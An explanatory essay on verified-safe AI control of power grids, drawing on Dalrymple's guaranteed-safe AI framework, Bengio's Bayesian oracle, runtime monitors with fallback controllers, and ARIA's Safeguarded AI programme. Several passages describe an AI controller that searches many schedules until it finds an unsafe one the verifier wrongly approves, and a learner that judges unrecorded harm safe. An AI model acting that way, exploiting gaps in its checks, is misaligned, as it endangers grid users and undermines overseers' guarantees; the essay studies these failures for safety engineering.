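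A grid specification looks easier to write than the other components, but people tend to specify the failures they already know about. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) gives the examples of never letting the voltage drop below a set level and always keeping some minutes of backup power. A minimum voltage would not have ruled out the start of the Iberian cascade, in which the voltage rose. The specification would also need a maximum voltage, which is simple to add once somebody has thought of it.

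The world model is harder. Suppose an AI controller for the imaginary 50-hertz grid in the governor example proposes importing 2.5 gigawatts through a single cable. The specification requires that losing any one component not lower the frequency by more than 0.5 hertz. Model A, which has no governor limit, predicts a fall of 0.25 hertz if the cable fails, so the verifier issues a certificate. If the real grid behaves like model B, losing the cable causes power cuts, even though the proof is correct for model A.

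Dalrymple and colleagues try to prevent this with the condition that the world model should include all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that matter to the specification and, "if feasible", over-approximate them. Model A fails this condition. The widened model, which allows any governor limit above 0.9 gigawatts, would meet it in this example, and the verifier would reject the import.

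The paper also ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. A black-box simulator trained on data is Level 1, a causal model that human experts have fully audited is Level 3, and a model formally verified as a sound simplification of physical laws is Level 4. An ordinary planning model of a grid would probably reach Level 3 at best. Its network equations follow from physics, but nobody can derive from physics how many air conditioners will stall in a voltage dip.

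As with conformance methods, recordings of past disturbances can disprove the claim that a model over-approximates the grid's behavior, but they can't prove it, because the claim covers every state the grid could be in and every disturbance that could hit it.

The condition also covers the effects of the AI system itself, which don't appear in recordings made before it was installed. Decades of recordings from a grid run by people can test a model's equations for lines and generators, but they provide little evidence about what happens when software changes the output of thousands of batteries every five minutes.

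### One error in a billion decisions

Critics of the framework say that the world is too complex for an accurate enough model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the guarantee can take the model's unreliability into account, and give a simple formula for doing so. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system is safe for $n$ steps according to the model, then the real system is safe with a probability of at least

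$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

A controller that makes a decision every five minutes makes 288 a day, or 105,120 a year. Dalrymple's 2025 article mentions that nuclear standards often require a chance of dangerous failure below 1 in 10,000 a year. To apply that figure to the grid controller, set

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{105{,}120} = 0.9999, \qquad \varepsilon \approx \frac{0.0001}{105{,}120} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{-10}.$$

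The model may therefore be wrong in about one decision in a billion. The permitted error also depends on how often the controller acts:

| Time between decisions | Decisions a year | Permitted error per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8,760 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 minutes | 105,120 | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 4 seconds | 7,884,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Engineers can't demonstrate such a low error rate by counting past successes. By the rule of three, they would need about 3.2 billion correct predictions in a row, or 30,000 years of decisions made every five minutes. Pooling data from a hundred grids would cut this to 300 years, but only if the model's errors were alike on all of them.

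Experts could also give an estimate. Someone who gives odds of one in ten can build a track record within a few dozen forecasts, but nobody can build one for odds of one in a billion, so no one could check whether the expert's confidence was justified.

Physics and inspection are more promising for some parts of the model. Kirchhoff's laws have no meaningful error rate at the scale of a power line, and an engineer can read a relay's setting instead of estimating it. The remaining error is mostly in parts nobody has inspected, such as consumers' appliances, and in mechanisms the model leaves out.

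A missing mechanism doesn't behave like a small, independent error at each step. If the model omits a protective function that trips solar plants at high voltage, it may be right on every ordinary day and wrong in all 288 decisions on a day with high voltage. Let $q$ be the probability that the model has such an omission and that it matters at some point in the year. Then the probability that the model is wrong at least once in the year is at most

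$$q + n\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ now covers only the other errors. If $q$ is 1 percent, this limit is a hundred times the target even with $\varepsilon = 0$. Millions of correct decisions on ordinary days hardly reduce $q$, because the omitted function would not have acted on those days anyway. Engineers therefore have to defend a claim about the whole year: that the chance of a relevant omission is below 1 in 10,000.

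The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every model error as if it led to a violation. Many errors are harmless, and others make the grid look more dangerous than it is. If only one error in a hundred led to a violation, the permitted $\varepsilon$ would rise to about 10⁻⁷. But engineers would have to know that fraction, and it depends on the same unmodelled behaviour.

### A controller that leaves the recorded conditions

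A useful controller can make a good model less accurate by changing how the grid is run. Dalrymple writes that grid operators keep extra fossil-fuel plants running because they don't know exactly how close they are to a blackout. Balancing supply and demand costs Britain's grid operator more than £3 billion a year, and wind and solar power go to waste. An AI controller would save money by keeping fewer plants in reserve and running equipment closer to its limits. Much of its economic value would therefore come from operating the grid in conditions that the historical record hardly covers, because human operators have avoided them.

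Suppose operators have run the grid with very few conventional plants on only two days a year. A 20-year record contains 40 such days. If a controller schedules 100 of them a year because they are cheaper, it will pass the 20-year total in about five months. Spain had few plants controlling its voltage on 28 April 2025, the day of its blackout, so a cost-saving controller could plausibly fail this way.

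A model learned from historical data can also be misled by the operators' habits. If they always switched on reactors when demand was low, the data isn't enough to separate the reactors' effect on voltage from the effect of low demand. The model may predict voltage well while operators keep this habit, but fail as soon as a controller leaves the reactors off when demand is low. A physics-based network model avoids this particular error because it calculates the effect of each reactor separately.

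People and other machines may also react to the controller. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that drives a million miles safely in tests, a result that may no longer hold if human drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. On a grid, battery owners might learn to anticipate the controller's instructions and charge at the same moment. Dalrymple and colleagues say developers should assume such changes will happen, because powerful AI is likely to create new situations.

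### Choosing the action that looks safest

A controller usually compares many possible actions before it picks one, which can turn a small model error into a large one even if the grid stays in familiar conditions. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates this with three alternatives that are each worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates each value with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so an analyst who picks that alternative should expect to get 0.85 less than estimated.

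The disappointment, or the amount by which the chosen option falls short of its estimate, grows with the number of alternatives. It averages 1.54 standard errors for ten alternatives, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. Suppose a controller compares a hundred schedules that would all keep the voltage 5 kilovolts below the level at which plants trip, and the model's estimate of this margin has a standard error of 2 kilovolts. On average, the best-looking schedule will have an estimated margin of about 10 kilovolts, twice the real one.

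A verifier that approves or rejects each schedule doesn't remove the problem. Suppose all hundred schedules are unsafe and would push the voltage 1 kilovolt above the trip level. The verifier approves a schedule only if the model shows a margin of at least 3 kilovolts. The model would have to be wrong by 4 kilovolts, or two standard deviations, which happens for 2.3 percent of schedules. But the chance that at least one of the hundred passes is

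$$1 - (1 - 0.023)^{100} \approx 0.90.$$

A controller that searches until it finds an approved schedule will usually end up with an unsafe one. This calculation assumes independent errors, but similar schedules tend to share the same model error, which makes the effect smaller. The effect is also smaller when the alternatives' true values differ, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in a correction to some of the paper's other figures.

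Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment that pulls extreme estimates back toward what is typical. If engineers know that real margins are usually about 5 kilovolts, with a standard deviation of 1, they should revise an estimate of 10 to

$$5 + \frac{1^2}{1^2 + 2^2}\,(10 - 5) = 6\ \text{kilovolts}.$$

Adjusting for a grid model's error works if the size of that error is known. But an estimate from past disturbances may be much too small for the unusual schedules that a controller finds.

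A true over-approximation would solve the problem, because the real outcome of every action would lie within the range that the verifier checks. The controller could not find an approved action that was unsafe, however hard it searched. But if the model fails to over-approximate for even one action in a million, a controller that compares millions of actions may well find that action, especially if the mechanism missing from the model is what makes it look attractive. In the governor example, a large import looks attractive because model A has no limit on the governors.

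### How far the framework's replies go

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to represent both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty assigns probabilities to outcomes, such as a 20 percent chance that a plant trips. For Knightian uncertainty, the model lists what could happen without probabilities, and the verifier has to check every possibility. They suggest using Knightian uncertainty for people, whose behaviour is too complex to predict. Engineers could treat unknown trip settings the same way, by allowing each plant in the model to trip at any voltage within some range.

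If the range is too wide, the model is useless because the verifier cannot approve any schedule. In the earlier cascade example, engineers who know nothing about the plants' settings may have to assume that each round of trips could be 1.2 times as large as the last, so any initial trip could grow into a blackout. If they inspect the settings and find that each round can be at most half as large as the last, the cascade stops.

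Operators could also act without that information. If enough extra plants controlled the voltage to halve its rise after each trip, each round would be 0.6 times as large as the last, even with the worst-case settings. An initial loss of 300 megawatts would then grow to no more than 750 megawatts. So an over-approximation can produce useful guarantees for a grid, but operators need either inspections or extra equipment to get them.

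Physics offers another way to make the world model trustworthy. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that current physics is accurate for almost anything an AI system would deal with on Earth, but admit that even perfect equations need data on the starting conditions. On a grid, the bigger obstacle is that software decides how an inverter responds to a fault. This could be an advantage, because the code is a precise mathematical object. If the manufacturer disclosed it, engineers could analyse what the inverter can do in situations that have never occurred. They could not do the same for the mixture of motors and appliances behind a substation.

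Another reply in the paper is that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must itself understand the world accurately, so accurate world models must be possible. This is less relevant to a grid, because a controller doesn't need to be that capable to cause a blackout. In July 2024, backup power supplies that merely counted voltage dips disconnected 1,500 megawatts of data centres.

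The most general reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions, and with a world model they are at least written down. This is a real benefit, because if a certificate for a Spanish grid controller had stated that no plant trips below 440 kilovolts, plant owners and regulators could have checked the claim. Without a certificate, operators make similar assumptions in their heads or in old planning studies. But only some of a written model's assumptions are visible. A model with no dip counter assumes that data centres don't count dips, and a reader will notice this assumption only if they already suspect it is wrong.

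### Dickson's critique

Andrew Dickson makes a broader case against formal guarantees for AI systems in the physical world. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that engineers can at best get guarantees about rough approximations of reality over short periods. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check that the design of its landing computer had no bugs. They did not prove that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer would not fail because of a defective transistor.

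Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, replies to Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model can be accurate without being exact. If a model correctly predicts only that a temperature will be below 50 degrees, a proof can still rely on that prediction. Similarly, a grid model doesn't have to predict the exact frequency after a fault if it correctly predicts that the frequency will stay above 49.5 hertz.

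One commenter on Ammann's reply, who attended the workshop where the framework paper began, finds it absurd to claim that such over-approximations can be both sound and useful. The cascade example suggests that this objection is too strong for a grid, since the model became useful once engineers had either inspected the settings or added voltage control. But the example has only two numbers, and nobody has shown that the same approach works for a national grid with thousands of plants and millions of appliances.

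Dickson's other objections also vary in how well they apply to grids. He doubts that anyone can model human bodies and minds well enough to prove that a new DNA sequence or a chatbot's answer is harmless. Grids are much easier to model, because people designed most of the equipment. He also argues that data on starting conditions are often the hardest to obtain. This was true of the August 1996 blackout, after which engineers needed nearly a year to reconstruct the state of the western American grid. A controller has to determine the grid's state every few minutes, though with far better instruments.

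Dickson's objection about checking a proof is the most serious one for grids. Even if the mathematics is right, someone has to confirm that the installed equipment matches the equipment described in the proof. Grid records contain many cases where it did not, such as the wrong voltage-control setting for Klamath Falls and the overlooked inverter protections at Odessa. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems would need intensive, continuous inspection. Power plants already undergo some testing, so more inspection is realistic, but it would also have to cover software updates and small rooftop systems.

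Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the framework, answers this kind of criticism in comments on Ammann's reply. He says engineers don't have to verify every existing system, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. A grid operator could do this by accepting only inverters with published, locked settings. Extending this to the whole grid would take decades, since existing equipment would have to wear out or be replaced.

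### A cautious average over theories

Engineers who can't settle on one world model can give several models to the verifier. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study how to do this when no one knows which model, or "theory", is true. Each theory starts with a prior weight, and Bayes' rule raises the weights of theories that predict the data well. Bengio and colleagues then look for the theory that predicts the most harm among those that are still plausible, instead of simply averaging the theories' predictions of harm.

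Suppose model A has a weight of 99.9 percent and model B 0.1 percent, and the recorded losses were all 1 gigawatt or less. Both models predict those losses equally well, so the record leaves the weights unchanged. A predicts that losing a single cable importing 2.5 gigawatts would cause no harm, while B predicts power cuts. The weighted average probability of harm is 0.1 percent, so a verifier with a 1 percent limit would approve the import. The cautious method rejects it because B is plausible enough to be considered.

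To decide what counts as plausible, Bengio and colleagues sort the theories by weight. They keep a theory if it has at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. They prove that if

$$\alpha < \delta \, P(\text{true theory}),$$

where $P$ is the prior weight, then with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ the true theory always stays on the list. The real probability of harm is then never higher than the most pessimistic prediction on the list. If B is true and $\delta$ is 5 percent, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.00005.

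This result doesn't require the data to be independent samples from unchanging conditions, so it can apply to a grid whose equipment and operation change. Unlike conformal prediction, it doesn't need future events to be exchangeable with past ones. However, the true theory must have a prior weight above zero. If nobody has thought of a governor limit, model B isn't on the list, so model A has all the weight and the method approves the import.

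Bengio and colleagues write that if the data are independent samples and the true theory is missing, the weights concentrate on the theories closest to the truth, as measured by how well they predict the data. For a grid, this would favour the models that best reproduce the recorded disturbances, which are mostly mild. Zhu and colleagues found that the load model that best fits a mild fault can be among the worst at predicting a severe one.

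Adding more theories makes it less likely that the correct one is missing, but even a very unlikely theory can then restrict the controller. Suppose engineers include a theory C in which any import above 1 gigawatt causes a blackout for an unknown reason, and give it a weight of 0.01 percent. C stays on the list at $\alpha = 0.00005$, so the verifier forbids all imports above 1 gigawatt. The record contains no imports that large, so it can't lower C's weight. To be 99.99 percent sure of keeping model B on the list, engineers would need an $\alpha$ below one in ten million, which would also keep even less likely theories on the list.

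The paper's experiment shows the same trade-off. An AI agent played a gambling machine with ten arms for up to 25 turns, and the machine exploded if a payout exceeded a threshold. The agent considered 1,024 theories about the arms, and the true one was always among them. Over 10,000 games with a very small $\alpha$, the cautious method rejected almost every action, so the machine rarely exploded but the agent won little. With an $\alpha$ close to 1, the method rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. With values in between, it did about as well as simple averaging.

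For this machine, a 95 percent guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. In separate runs with large values of $\alpha$, the method usually underestimated the risk of the dangerous arms. Bengio and colleagues write that the problems to solve include excessive caution and the difficulty of calculating the weights for realistic theories. They also suggest that using theories of only part of the world might remove the need to include a complete, true theory.

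They also point out that a theory that predicts when harm occurs and a theory that predicts when someone records harm fit the data equally well until a harmful event goes unrecorded. After that, the data favour the second theory. This problem already exists on grids, because European incident rules count an overvoltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. An AI system that learned about harm from the official list would learn that short overvoltages are safe.

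### Monitoring and a fallback controller

Engineers who can't prove in advance that the model is right can still watch for signs of error. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the AI system while it runs, so that if measurements contradict the world model, a trustworthy backup system takes over and brings everything to a safe state. They note that switching the AI off isn't always safe, for example when it is driving a car. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a backup controller that performs less well in normal conditions but has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations.

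The commenter who criticised over-approximation thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed in the guarantee. A reasonable answer is that the certificate guarantees safety if the grid behaves as the model allows, and the monitor checks whether it does.

In the Iberian blackout, the first large trip came at 12:32:57, in Granada, and the peninsula began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe 22 seconds later. A controller that acts every five minutes would have had only a 7 percent chance of making any decision in that time. Ordinary telemetry would have delivered five or six readings, while PMUs would have recorded at least 660. A monitor therefore needs PMU data and has to start the fallback automatically.

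The monitor would also have had to detect the danger from the first trip, because only three of the 22 seconds remained after the next large one, when 727 megawatts tripped in Badajoz. Grids lose plants of 355 megawatts fairly often, and a monitor that started the fallback each time would be a nuisance. It could have singled out this trip if it had received the voltage reading from the plant's terminals and the model had predicted that the plant would stay connected at that voltage.

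Power electronics can respond well within nineteen seconds, but the fallback controller can only use equipment that is ready to respond. In Spain, neither the reactors nor most wind and solar plants could respond to the voltage automatically. The fallback controller also needs its own world model, at least to tell which actions help, since disconnecting consumers can make an overvoltage worse. This model can be simpler and more cautious. For example, it could assume that any plant may trip above 435 kilovolts, but operators would then have to reserve enough equipment in advance to keep the voltage below that level.

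The power swings began at 12:03, which left half an hour to respond, enough for six five-minute decisions and for staff to reconnect reactors. But a monitor might not have treated the swings as a warning, since the operators calmed them and the voltage stayed within its permitted range. If the world model had assumed that conventional plants followed their reactive power instructions, measurements could have shown by then, and probably days earlier, that this was wrong. No measurement could have revealed a wrong assumption about trip settings until the first plant tripped.

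Monitoring therefore catches gradual errors well but hidden thresholds poorly. Watching for unfamiliar operating conditions may work better for thresholds than watching for wrong predictions. On the morning of 28 April, a simple count would have shown that unusually few plants were available to control the voltage. A fallback rule could have triggered a request for more of them hours before the swings began, though it would also have triggered some unnecessary requests on other days.

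Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest certifying the controller for a limited time and switching to a safe mode unless the verifier renews the certificate. With an error of 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision, the risk for one day is about 1 in 3.7 million. Over 365 days it adds up to 1 in 10,000 again, so short certificates don't reduce the yearly risk by themselves. They help because engineers can update the model each day to match the plants that are running.

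### ARIA's grid projects and its change of direction

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, set up the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to test these ideas in practice. The programme, which Dalrymple led at first, aimed to build the mathematical tools, train controllers that a verifier could check, and put at least one of them into use. In a 2024 plan, Dalrymple named electricity balancing as a possible early demonstration.

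According to the plan, a suitable application should be well understood in principle and not too hard to measure in detail. Its main difficulty should be the number of moving parts. A grid only partly fits this description. Engineers understand the lines and generators well, but in Spain and Texas they lacked the trip settings of many plants, and no instruments measure what every consumer has switched on.

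One of the programme's grid projects, SAGEflex, deals with electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. Together these could provide as much flexibility as several large power plants, but there are too many for one central computer to direct. AI agents could coordinate them, but according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, grid operators haven't adopted such methods because they lack safety guarantees.

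PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists GradMAP, a method for training large groups of devices to work together within the network's limits, among the project's main results so far. The researchers also showed that data centres could help stabilise the grid's frequency by using an AI controller to limit their processors' power. The project describes neither result as having a formal safety certificate. Its plans included connecting its software to ARIA's verification tools and working out what those tools would need to do.

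ARIA has since dropped the planned second phase of applications in cyber-physical systems, which are software-controlled physical systems such as power grids. First-phase projects will run to their scheduled end, and a few may be extended. In May 2026 ARIA revised the programme to focus on general verification tools and cybersecurity, and it is now putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* still lists energy grid balancing as a possible demonstration area.

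ARIA says it changed direction because frontier AI had advanced faster than it expected, and high-risk AI might become openly available after all. It decided that cybersecurity was the most urgent use for its tools. It doesn't cite any problem with grid models, so the decision isn't evidence that a grid controller can't be certified. But in changing direction, the programme cancelled the phase in which a certified controller might have been tested on a real grid.
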